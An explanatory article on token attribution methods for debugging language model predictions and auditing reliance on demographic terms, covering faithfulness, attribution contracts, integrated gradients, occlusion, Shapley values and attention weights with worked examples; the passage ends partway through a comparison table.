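# Using token-level attribution to debug language model predictions and detect reliance on demographic features

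## What token attribution is and what it is used for

Token attribution methods estimate how much each piece of text in a language model's input contributed to something the model wrote. Engineers use them to find out why a model produced a wrong word, whether an answer drew on the document the user supplied, and whether it depended on a person's gender, race or religion. The methods give each piece of input a score, which software usually displays as shading over the text. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) formally defines an attribution method as any function that takes a model, an input, the text the model generated from it, and a list of "sources" within the input, and returns one score per source. Each score is meant to reflect that source's influence on the generated text. The definition doesn't specify what "influence" means, which is much of what makes the subject difficult.

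### How a language model arrives at a word

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words: "Explanation" might split into "Expl" and "anation". The model first swaps each token for an embedding, a long list of numbers whose values come from training. The network transforms these lists layer by layer and ends with a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

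p(w) = exp(u_w) / Σ_v exp(u_v)

where u_w is the logit of token w and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary.

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a four-word vocabulary. After "So long and thanks for", the logits are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Exponentiating them gives roughly 3.32, 2.46, 1.11 and 0.61, and dividing each by their sum, about 7.5, gives probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program running the model then either picks the most likely token or, more commonly, samples one according to the probabilities. It appends that token to the input and runs the whole calculation again, so if it chose "all", the next word depends on "So long and thanks for all". The tokens the model has already written are called its generated prefix, and from the second step onwards they are part of the input,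 just like the user's words.

When output tokens are drawn at random, attribution can only partly explain why a particular token appeared. In the toy example, "your" would be drawn about 15 times in 100. Attribution can explain its logit of 0.1, but no input token explains why it was drawn on this particular run.

### The attribution table

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) treats each step of generation as a classification problem. The classes are the tokens in the vocabulary, and the input grows by one token at each step. Attributing one step gives a row of scores, so attributing a whole text gives a table with one row for each generated token.

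*Inseq* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2023), a paper introducing a software library for token attribution, includes a small table of attribution scores for a translation. The model M2M-100 translated "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means that the male teacher loses *his* job. Each row below is a word the model generated. The first five columns of scores are for the English input, and the last four are for the Dutch words already generated.

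| Word written | The | teacher | loses | her | job | De | leraar | verliest | zijn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| De | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 0.10 | – | – | – | – |
| leraar | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.23 | – | – | – |
| verliest | 0.04 | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | – | – |
| zijn | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.18 | – |
| baan | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.26 |

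Some cells are blank because a word can only depend on words before it. In the row for the mistake, "zijn", the English "teacher" scores 0.03, while the Dutch "leraar", a masculine noun the model had just generated, scores 0.13. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a strong prior bias towards masculine forms, visible in both the noun and the pronoun, may have caused the error.

The highest score in that row, however, belongs to "her", the word the model got wrong. The scores in this table measure only the size of a contribution, so a high score means that "zijn" depended on "her" in some way, not that the model handled "her" correctly. Anyone who checked only that the pronoun had a high score would have missed the error.

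Attribution scores also depend on choices the analyst makes beforehand. The analyst chooses how to compute the scores, whether by deleting tokens and rerunning the model or from the model's gradients. The analyst also chooses which output to explain and which tokens may receive a score. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) argues that the scores have no fixed meaning until those last two choices are made.

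Input attribution scores the text given to the model. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "component attribution" for scoring the neurons, attention heads or layers inside the model. Data attribution scores the training examples that shaped the model.

### Three questions for the scores

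Token attribution can help explain why a model predicted a particular word. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a course page from an interpretability research group, uses the example "The key to the cabinets are", where the verb should be "is". If "cabinets" has a high score for "are", the model has probably matched the verb to the nearest noun instead of the subject, "key", and whoever is fixing the model knows where to look next.

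Token attribution can help check whether a model used the right context. Suppose a model summarises a company's annual report and includes the year the company was founded. The year may come from the report or from parametric memory, which is what the model retains from training. If both give the same year, the summary alone doesn't show which one the model used. If the report corrects an old error, the two differ, and it becomes important to know whether the digits in the report influenced the summary. Parametric memory also complicates tests of attribution methods. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes a test that removes the source sentences a method has identified and measures how much the output changes. The effect was limited for every method compared, which the paper explains by models' ability to write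 plausible text from memory.

Token attribution can also be used to check whether a demographic term affected a prediction. For example, when an employer asks a model to estimate a salary from a CV, an analyst may want to know whether "Mrs." or "Emily" contributed to the estimate. This use requires more terminology than the other two and depends more on the scores being correct.

### Faithfulness and plausibility

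A map of token scores can be convincing even when it misrepresents how the model reached its output. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties that researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process.

The cabinets example shows how easily a map that looks right can be mistaken for one that accurately shows what the model did. People make the same mistake in their own writing, so a map with "cabinets" in dark shading looks right to them. It would look equally right if the method shaded whichever noun was closest to the verb, regardless of what the model had done. Conversely, a map that puts most of its weight on a comma looks absurd but may accurately show that the model relied on the comma.

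Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their performance improves, even though the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model decided. So neither human approval nor better task performance can establish that an explanation is faithful. Experts cannot judge this by inspection either, because if they already understood the model, they would not need the explanation. In the paper's courtroom example, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation of it. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because the judge will rely on it.

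They also think perfect faithfulness is out of reach, because an explanation loses information by simplifying and will misrepresent the model on some inputs. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Researchers have not settled how to measure that. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, as *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out, so researchers rely on indirect tests, which make different assumptions and give results that vary across tasks and models. Sarti and colleagues tell users of their own library not to use its explanations in high-risk or user-facing settings, and hiring is surely one of those. An engineer can still use attribution to investigate a suspected problem, but a CV with highlighted words is poor evidence to show a rejected applicant.

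### Demographic terms, proxies and swaps

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or religion, on which law or policy restricts discrimination. A demographic term is a token that states or directly signals a protected attribute, such as "she", "Muslim" or a first name. *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), a study of hate-speech detection, compiles lists of demographic terms for race, gender and religion and examines their attribution scores.

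First names are a less precise signal than pronouns. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) uses 320 American first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and gender. Its group labels describe what a name signals and make no claim about the identity of any person with that name. A name can also suggest income, education and citizenship, so race may be only part of the reason an output changes with the name.

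A proxy is an input that correlates with a demographic attribute without naming it. Examples include dialect, the college on a CV, and membership of a professional society.

The standard way to test how a demographic term affects a prediction is the counterfactual swap, in which the analyst replaces the terms for one group with those for another, leaves the rest of the text unchanged, and compares the outputs. If the estimated salary for a CV changes when "Emily" becomes "Ryan", the estimate depends on the name, at least for that CV. A swap tests only the terms the analyst thought to change, while attribution scores every eligible token in the text, including proxies that nobody anticipated.

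*Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani et al., 2026) gives some idea of how much proxies for demographic features can affect a model's predictions. The experiment used twelve versions of each of 2,484 anonymised CVs, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. The versions of each CV had identical work history, education and skills, but differed in name, honorific, pronouns, a line about affiliations and languages, and descriptive wording, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. Five models estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. When instructed to consider the entire profile, all five models gave the male versions a higher average salary in both roles, by between 0.98% and 2.82%.

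The researchers then tested four models on 300 of the CVs, varying the wording separately from the name, honorific and pronouns. With the wording held constant, the male name, honorific and pronouns raised the salary estimate in three of the four models in the recruiter role, but in only one in the senior role. The male-coded wording raised it in all four models in both roles. An auditor who swapped only names and pronouns would have passed some of these models, even though words such as "decisive" still raised their estimates. The exact balance between the two effects probably does not carry over to real CVs, because Keita and colleagues added the stereotypes deliberately, partly using phrases that a language model generated and no human raters had checked.

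### When dependence is a fault

Dependence on a demographic term is not wrong in itself. If an English sentence says that a mechanic told someone she had finished a repair, "she" is the only word that indicates the mechanic's gender. Spanish marks gender on the noun, so a translation model needs the pronoun to choose "la mecánica". Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, found that translation errors of this kind were associated with low attribution scores for the pronoun, which means the fault was too little dependence on a demographic term. If the pronoun is "they", either Spanish form is correct, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for Evaluating Machine Translation Bias* (2025).

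An applicant's first name, by contrast, has no bearing on whether they can do the job, so a model that marks a CV down because of it is at fault, whichever group benefits. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen models as CV screeners and found that the racial gap had changed direction between generations. Among OpenAI's models, it went from 2.12 percentage points in favour of White applicants in 2023 to 0.61 points in favour of Black applicants in 2024, and there was no significant gap in 2026. An auditor checking only for bias in favour of White applicants would have missed the 2024 gap. The paper counts a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

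Token attribution measures how much a prediction depends on each token. A person has to judge whether that dependence is acceptable, using a standard from outside the model, such as Spanish grammar, the requirements of the job or discrimination law. In hate-speech detection, Wang and colleagues left comments containing slurs out of their study, because a slur can reasonably count as direct evidence that a comment is toxic. Ordinary group names are harder to judge. A classifier has to take account of the word "Muslim" to recognise an attack on Muslims, but it is at fault if the word alone makes it flag a comment about a Muslim neighbour's garden. The score on "Muslim" could be identical in both comments, so only someone who reads them can tell which one shows a problem.

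## Deciding what the scores should explain

Suppose a user asks a model to translate "The dog is black" into French, and the model writes "Le chien est noir". "Le chien est" makes an adjective likely, and "chien" is masculine, which favours "noir" over the feminine "noire", but the meaning comes from "black". Nguyen uses this example to show how one attribution method can produce different maps for the same word. The French words get most of the attribution if they can receive scores, but "black" gets most of it if only the English prompt can. Neither map is wrong, but an analyst can't interpret either one without first deciding what question it should answer.

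### The five choices

Nguyen wants analysts to state five things before they interpret any scores, and calls the full statement an Attribution Contract. The initials spell SCOPE.

- Score: the number that the method divides among the tokens, such as the logit of "noir" or its probability.
- Conditioning: whatever the analyst holds fixed. A fixed token stays in the input and the model still reads it, but the method never alters it and gives it no credit.
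- Output: the text to explain, which could be "noir" alone or the whole French sentence.
- Process: the way the model generates text. Most models write from left to right. Diffusion language models instead refine a whole sequence over several rounds, so an analyst could ask which round settled on "Paris" as the capital of France.
- Eligible features: the tokens, or other parts of the process, that may receive a score.

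For models that write from left to right, Nguyen describes three common settings.

| Setting | Output | Held fixed | Eligible tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | One token | Nothing | Prompt and generated prefix |
| Prompt-conditioned | One token | Generated prefix | Prompt |
| Span-level | The whole generated text | Generated text | Prompt |

The score in the first two settings is usually the log-probability of the chosen token. In the span-level setting it is the sum over all the tokens the model wrote:

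log p(y₁ … y_T | x) = Σ_t log p(y_t | x, y₁ … y_{t−1})

where x is the prompt and y_t is the token written at step t. If the analyst removes a prompt token and recomputes this sum for the same text, the drop shows how much that text depended on the token. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (2024) uses the average instead of the sum. For any one output this leaves the ranking of prompt tokens unchanged, and it makes outputs of different lengths easier to compare.

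For models that return only text and no logits, the same paper compares the original output with what the model writes from the altered prompt, for example by using a second model to estimate whether the original output entails the new one. This changes the question slightly, from how likely the original text was to what the model would have written instead.

A span-level score is a poor choice for finding the source of one wrong word. If a 40-token sentence contains a wrong year, the year accounts for only a few of the 40 terms in the sum, and the prompt tokens that influenced the rest of the sentence will probably receive the highest scores.

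Holding the generated text fixed also leaves out indirect effects. In the translation, "dog" led the model to write "chien", which then made "noir" more likely. With the French prefix fixed, the score for "dog" does not include this effect. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* criticises prompt-only attribution for this omission, which matters most when a model reasons in writing before it answers.

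### The self-attribution fallacy

Engineers can easily compute scores in the local next-token setting and then misread them as prompt-conditioned. Nguyen calls this the self-attribution fallacy. In Nguyen's example, a model summarises a document and includes a fact that the document doesn't contain. An engineer runs an attribution method on the invented token, with the document and the partly written summary as input. Most of the attribution goes to the summary words just before the invented token, and very little to the document. The engineer concludes that the document had nothing to do with the error.

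The scores don't support that conclusion. The words just before a token usually help to predict it, whether or not something in the document also contributed. To find out which part of the document contributed to the invented fact, the engineer has to hold the summary text generated so far fixed and assign scores only to the document's tokens.

The two readings suggest different fixes. If the model's own words caused the error, the engineer would change how it generates text, perhaps by adjusting the sampling settings. If a passage in the document caused it, the engineer would check that passage for problems such as ambiguity or text garbled by a file conversion.

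The prompt-conditioned setting can also mislead. When only the document's tokens are scored, one of them will always rank highest, even if the document hardly affected the prediction. Software that rescales the scores to add up to 100% hides this, so the engineer should look at the raw scores first.

### How much the choices matter

Nguyen measured the effect of these choices on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, using 120 questions from the public dataset Natural Questions Open. The model answered each question in at most 16 tokens, always picking the most likely next token. Nguyen computed the attributions with integrated gradients, which adds up the gradients of the score as the input changes gradually from a reference, here all-zero embeddings, to the real input.

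When every token could receive attribution, the generated prefix received 29% on average, the question 25%, and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) 10%. The remaining 36% went to template tokens, which mark where each part of the conversation begins and ends. Much of that went to the marker that opens the input, which has no content. If software hid the template tokens and rescaled the rest, the prefix would appear to receive 45% and the question 39%.

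Nguyen then held the prefix fixed and scored the prompt again. The new ranking of the prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the earlier one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship, and on average only 56% of the top five tokens were the same. With integrated gradients, an analyst therefore can't get a prompt-conditioned map by computing a local one and deleting the prefix scores, because the prefix starts from zero along with everything else in the local setting but keeps its real value throughout in the prompt-conditioned one. Deleting one token at a time, with all the others in place, would avoid this problem because each prompt token would get the same score in both settings.

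The prefix's share probably grows in longer outputs. Cho, Roh and Kim (2026), in *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms*, measured it in Qwen3-4B with a different method that traces influence through features inside the network. The prompt dominated at first, the two shares were about equal around the 25th generated token, and by the 30th the model's own text had about 55%. An engineer investigating an error late in a long summary is therefore especially likely to see a map dominated by the summary itself.

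### Logit, log-probability or probability

Changing only the score also reorders the prompt tokens. Nguyen compared three scores for the same output token and found rank correlations of 0.57 between logit and log-probability, 0.62 between logit and probability, and 0.47 between log-probability and probability. This may seem odd, because all three put the candidate next words in the same order. But attribution with gradients depends on how fast a score changes as the input changes, and there the three differ:

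∇ log p_w = ∇u_w − Σ_v p_v ∇u_v

∇p_w = p_w ∇ log p_w

Here ∇ is the gradient with respect to the input, u_w is the logit of token w, and p_w is its probability. The first equation subtracts the probability-weighted average of the gradients of all the logits. An input token that raises every logit equally therefore gets credit when the scores explain the logit but none when they explain the log-probability.

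The second equation multiplies the log-probability's gradient by p_w. At any single point, this scales every input token's score by the same amount, so their order stays the same. But integrated gradients sums the gradients at many points, and p_w differs between them, so points where w is likely count for more. The correlation of 0.47 is therefore partly a product of the method.

The choice of score also affects other methods. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) studied activation patching, which copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In one test on GPT-2 XL, the last token of a sentence's subject had 4.33 times the effect of the subject's middle tokens when the score was a probability, but only 1.22 times when it was the difference between two logits.

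*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes weaknesses of each score. Logits have an arbitrary baseline, since adding 1 to all of them leaves the output probabilities unchanged. Log-probability barely changes once a token is already much more likely than the others. Probability exaggerates effects near the middle of its range. Adding 2 to a logit can raise the token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started.

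Nguyen's figures come from applying one attribution method to short factual answers from one small model, so they are weak evidence about the size of these effects elsewhere. Some of the reordering may also be numerical error, because integrated gradients is hard to compute accurately for models like OLMoE.

### Models that switch between experts

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Its layers contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few experts it scores highest. Changing the input can therefore change which experts process it.

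Integrated gradients should satisfy a rule called completeness, which says that the attribution scores add up to the change in the model's score between the reference input and the real one:

Σ_i A_i = f(x) − f(x₀)

where A_i is the attribution of token i, f is the score being explained, x is the real input and x₀ the reference input. In practice the method uses a limited number of steps, which leaves a gap between the two sides. For a smooth function, the gap shrinks as the steps increase.

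On 60 of the questions, Nguyen found a median gap of 56% of the score change with 20 steps, 121% with 50 and 47% with 200. When Nguyen made the model keep the experts it had selected for the real input, the gap fell to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200. Fixing the experts probably narrowed the gap because the score jumps when the router swaps one expert for another, and gradients, which measure slopes, miss those jumps. In a diffusion model whose discrete choices stay fixed during attribution, the gap mostly shrank as Nguyen added steps.

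Larger and newer models seem to have the same problem. *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used gradients and second derivatives to predict how replacing experts would change the difference between two answers' logits. It scored experts instead of input tokens, so its results are better evidence about the cause of the error than about its size in a token map. On Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the average error fell from 0.0553 to 0.000249 when later layers had to keep their original experts. The replacements still had 91% of their usual average effect, so the error didn't fall merely because there was little left to predict. Increasing the number of steps from five to twenty only reduced the error from 0.05692 to 0.05691.

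Fixing the experts makes the arithmetic work better, but it also changes what the scores explain. They no longer include any influence a prompt token has by causing the router to select a different expert. When recording what was held fixed, an analyst should note whether the experts could change.

The ranking can still be useful when the gap is large. Nguyen removed tokens from OLMoE's input in order of their attribution scores, letting the choice of experts change, and compared the results with random orders. The attribution ranking did better for 91% of the output tokens. In the reverse test, which restored tokens one by one, it did better for 78%. The size of the gap was only weakly related to success in either test. It seems safer to rely on the order of the tokens than on the exact sizes of their scores. The shares of 29% for the prefix and 25% for the question are calculated from those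 sizes, so the difference between them probably isn't meaningful.

### The contrastive score

When a model writes the wrong word, the engineer often knows what it should have written. The contrastive score makes use of this. It is the logit of the token the model produced, a, minus the logit of an alternative called the foil, b:

c = u_a − u_b

The difference is the same with log-probabilities, because the term that turns logits into probabilities is identical for both tokens and cancels out, so c = log(p_a / p_b). In the earlier example of "So long and thanks for", the logits of "all" and "the" were 1.2 and 0.9. Their contrastive score is 0.3, so "all" is about 1.35 (e^0.3) times as likely as "the". A score of 1 would make it about 2.7 times as likely.

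An attribution method can then divide c among the input tokens. The simplest way is to remove a token and measure the change in c. If c falls, the token favoured a over the foil, b, and if c rises, it favoured b.

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) shows how a foil can help explain why a model chose one word over another. GPT-2 continued "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". Ordinary attribution tends to favour the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains why the verb ends in "-ing" but not why the model chose "barking". When the foil is "crying", which fits the grammar equally well, "dog" becomes important, and when the foil is "walking", "stop" becomes important.

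The choice of foil can also show that the prefix needs to be eligible for scores. In another of their examples, a model translated "You cannot bring your dog here" into French and used the polite "votre" for "your". An ordinary map highlighted only English words, which don't indicate how formal the French should be. With the informal "ton" as the foil, the map highlighted the polite forms "Vous" and "pouvez", which the model had already written. An analyst who scored only the English words would have missed them.

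The contrastive score is best for explaining why the model wrote one token instead of another, such as "he" instead of "she" or "Yes" instead of "No". It is a poor choice when many continuations would be acceptable. In *Jacobian Scopes*, Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a line from Dante that a model could translate in many ways. Any single target token would be arbitrary, so they measure which input tokens most affect the whole probability distribution.

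Finding a good foil can be hard even when the output is clearly wrong. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for suitable token pairs in 926 failures by small models on four benchmarks. They took the first token at which the model left a correct path, then looked for the highest-ranked alternative that put it back on one. They also required a logit difference above 1, partly because rounding inside the model can shift the difference by about 0.5. Only 17% of the failures on long agent tasks met all the conditions, compared with 41% of those in mathematics. Looser conditions would admit more cases but give less assurance that the model went wrong at the chosen token.

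The two logits should also be recorded separately. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the logit difference can grow because the foil became less likely, with no change in the token of interest. They still trust the logit difference most when scores disagree.

### A specification to fill in

The table below can be filled in before any scores are computed. Its example is the earlier Dutch translation of "The teacher loses her job", which used "zijn" (his) instead of "haar" (her). The last row follows Nguyen's rule that a test should alter only the eligible tokens and measure the same score.

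| Item | What to write down | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Question | The decision to explain, in one sentence | Why did the model write "zijn" instead of "haar"? |
| Score | The exact number to divide among the tokens | Logit of "zijn" minus logit of "haar" |
| Conditioning | Anything the method must not alter, including expert choices | Nothing |
| Output | The token or span | "zijn", the fourth Dutch word |
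| Process | How the model generates text | Left to right |
| Eligible features | Every token that may receive a score | The English sentence and "De leraar verliest" |
| Test | What to alter and what to measure | Remove the highest-scoring eligible tokens and recompute the same logit difference |

The Dutch prefix is eligible to receive scores here because the masculine noun "leraar" may have influenced the choice of pronoun. The earlier scores for this translation had no sign, so they couldn't show which pronoun "her" pushed the model towards. With this specification and a method that gives signed scores, a negative score for "her" would mean that it pushed the model towards "haar" but something else outweighed it. A large positive score for "leraar" would fit the masculine bias that Sarti and colleagues suspected. If "her" scored close to zero, the engineer would need to find out why it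 had so little effect.

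## Computing the scores

After completing the specification, the analyst has to choose a method for dividing the score among the eligible tokens. Two methods can give the same word very different scores, even for the same output of the same model. A simple invented example shows why.

A model reads "Maria works as a nurse, and" and continues with "she". The score to explain is the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he". Let n be 1 if "nurse" is present and 0 if it is missing, let m do the same for "Maria", and suppose that the score is

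f = n + 2m − 0.8nm

With neither word present, f is 0 and the two pronouns are equally likely. "Nurse" alone raises f to 1.0, "Maria" alone raises it to 2.0, and the two together raise it to 2.2. The last term keeps the total below 3.0 because the occupation adds little once the name suggests a woman. An auditor would want to know how much "nurse" contributed, since inferring gender from an occupation relies on a stereotype, whereas the name is a reasonable clue to the pronoun.

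### Gradients

If n and m are dials that can take any value from 0 to 1, the gradients of the score are

∂f/∂n = 1 − 0.8m

∂f/∂m = 2 − 0.8n

With both dials at 1, "nurse" gets 0.2 and "Maria" gets 1.2. In a real model, the dials are the numbers in each token's embedding. Software computes all the gradients with one forward pass, which is an ordinary run of the model, and one backward pass, which works through the same calculation in reverse. This requires the model's weights.

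A plain gradient measures sensitivity, which is different from contribution. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with two investments whose final value is 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. An extra dollar does far more good in the second investment. But someone who put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second owes $105,000 of the final sum to the first and only $10,000 to the second. Gradient times input makes this correction:

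A_i = x_i × ∂f/∂x_i

In the nurse example both inputs equal 1, so the scores stay at 0.2 and 1.2.

Both versions fail where the model's output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, although it is the only reason the output isn't 0. Similarly, a token that has made the model almost certain can get a low attribution score.

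### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients gets round the flat stretch because it covers the whole path from the reference input, x₀, to the real input, x:

A_i = (x_i − x₀_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x₀ + α(x − x₀)) / ∂x_i dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the real input. In the example, the reference is n = m = 0, so n and m increase together. The gradient for "nurse" falls steadily from 1.0 to 0.2, averaging 0.6, and the gradient for "Maria" falls steadily from 2.0 to 1.2, averaging 1.6. The two scores add up to 2.2, which equals the change in f between the reference and the real input.

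According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this property, completeness, gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. A score of 0.6 is 0.6 out of 2.2, in the same units as the logits. The gradient-times-input scores add up to 1.4, which doesn't correspond to any particular quantity.

No word has an all-zero embedding, but Sundararajan and colleagues argue that the all-zero reference works for text because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. Other references give different scores. If the reference already contains "Maria" and lacks only "nurse", only n varies along the path, and "nurse" gets 0.2.

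Each step along the path takes a forward and a backward pass. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum of the scores within 5% of the true change, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking the sum each time. On a mixture-of-experts model, more steps may not close the gap, as happened with OLMoE.

### Occlusion

Occlusion removes one token at a time and records how far the score falls:

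A_i = f(x) − f(x without token i)

Removing "nurse" lowers the score from 2.2 to 2.0, so its attribution is 0.2. Removing "Maria" instead lowers the score to 1.0, so its attribution is 1.2. These occlusion results match gradient times input only because f is linear in each word separately. In a real network the two usually differ, since occlusion measures the effect of removing a word entirely, while the gradient measures only the slope at the current input.

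A prompt of N tokens needs N + 1 forward passes and no gradients. For a single output token, this takes more computation than gradient times input, which needs one backward pass. The difference shrinks as the output gets longer, because if the analyst holds the generated text fixed, one forward pass gives the probability of every token in it. For a 500-token prompt and a 100-token answer, 501 forward passes score every prompt token against every answer token, while gradient times input needs 100 backward passes, one for each answer token.

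The analyst also has to decide how to remove a word. Deleting "Maria" leaves "works as a nurse, and", and the broken grammar may cause some of the change in the score. ReAGent, a method for generative models, instead substitutes plausible words. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) notes that ReAGent takes these words from a second language model, RoBERTa, which makes the altered text more natural but requires more computation. In a bias audit, however, plausible words for "Maria works as a ___" may well be other occupations that people associate with women, and swapping "nurse" for "receptionist" would make the stereotype look weaker than it is.

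### Shapley values and fitted approximations

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. The method adds the tokens to an empty prompt one by one, in every possible order, and averages the change that each token makes when it arrives. As a formula,

φ_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (N − |S| − 1)! / N! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

where S runs over every set of tokens that leaves out token i, and |S| is the number of tokens in it. The example has only two orders. If "nurse" comes first it adds 1.0, and if it comes after "Maria" it adds 0.2, so its Shapley value is 0.6. "Maria" adds 2.0 or 1.2 and gets 1.6.

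Shapley values match integrated gradients here because the overlap is a simple product, which both methods split equally. The two methods can give different results for other scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a score equal to the smaller of two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a reference of zero. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, since raising the other makes no difference anywhere along the path, while Shapley values give each input half. The researchers call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective".

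An exact calculation requires scoring every subset of the N tokens, which takes 2^N forward passes. That is 1,024 passes for ten tokens and over a billion for thirty. *OrdShap* (2025) describes two common shortcuts: sampling random orders, and fitting the values by least squares to a sample of subsets. Each sampled order takes about N passes, so 100 orders for a 500-token prompt take about 50,000.

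*llmSHAP* (2025) shows that storing and reusing earlier results reduces computation while preserving the properties that make Shapley values attractive. Restricting the calculation to a sliding window of nearby tokens also reduces computation, but the scores may no longer add up to the total, and two tokens with identical effects may get different scores.

LIME, a related method, fits a simple formula, such as a + bn + cm, to the model's scores on many altered prompts and uses b and c as the attribution scores. Fitting the formula to all four versions of the nurse sentence with equal weight gives b = 0.6 and c = 1.6. Fitting it only to the original and the two versions with one word missing gives b = 0.2 and c = 1.2. LIME usually gives more weight to prompts close to the original, so the weighting, which few users check, affects how large the stereotype appears.

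### Propagation

Propagation methods start from the output score and pass it back through the network layer by layer, dividing it at each neuron among that neuron's inputs. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, is

r_i = Σ_j ( z_ij / Σ_k z_kj ) × r_j

where r_j is the share that neuron j has received and z_ij is what neuron i sent to it during the forward pass. If a neuron holding 6 points of the score received inputs of 2 and 1, it passes 4 points to the first input and 2 to the second. DeepLIFT uses a similar rule but measures everything relative to a reference input. Both cost about as much as one backward pass.

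Products are a problem for these rules. The term −0.8nm depends on both words, and the arithmetic doesn't determine how to divide it between them. An equal split gives "nurse" 0.6 and "Maria" 1.6. Treating m as a fixed switch and assigning the whole term to "nurse" gives 0.2 and 2.0. Both pairs add up to the correct total of 2.2. Ancona and colleagues found that DeepLIFT's scores could fail to add up to the correct total, and that the method gave poor results, in an older kind of network that multiplies signals together. Current language models multiply signals in every attention layer.

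AttnLRP is a version of LRP with rules for attention, and *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) notes that it can score both input tokens and values inside the model. *From Heuristic Selection to Automated Algorithm Design* (2026) used it to analyse complex prompts because it is fast and concentrates the scores on few tokens. Software that runs AttnLRP needs rules suited to the model's architecture, so it may not support a newly released model right away.

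### Why attention weights are a poor substitute

In each attention layer, the model updates its information about each position with a weighted average of information from that position and earlier ones. The weights add up to 1, and a program can read them after a single forward pass, which makes them convenient candidates for attribution scores.

An attention weight measures how much of a token's information the model takes in, but not how much information the token carries. Suppose "nurse" has a weight of 0.7 and carries a signal of 0.1 towards "she", while "Maria" has a weight of 0.3 and carries a signal of 4. "Nurse" then contributes 0.07 and "Maria" 1.2. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* that weights also leave out influence that passes through connections that skip the attention step and through the layers between attention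 steps. They cite earlier work showing that researchers can often change the weights without much effect on the prediction.

Attention weights can't show why a model preferred "she" to "he". The model computes them before it has any logits, so they are the same whichever pronoun the analyst wants to explain. They are also never negative, so they can't show that a word counted against the output.

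Attention rollout, which combines the weights across layers, is somewhat better than a single layer's weights but has the same limits. Pramanik and colleagues compared token rankings with the effect of replacing each token's internal signal in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Rollout's rankings had a correlation of 0.49 with those effects, higher than plain gradients at 0.41 but below the best method at 0.78.

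### How a real cue hides a stereotype

The table sets out what each method gives for the nurse sentence and what it would cost on a prompt of N tokens.

| Method | Model runs | Access needed | "nurse" | "Maria" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 1 forward, 1 backward | Weights | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Occlusion | N + 1 forward | Log-probabilities | 0.2 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Integrated gradients from zero | Usually 20–300 forward and backward | Weights | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
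| Shapley values | 2^N forward, or about N per sampled order | Log-probabilities | 0.6 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
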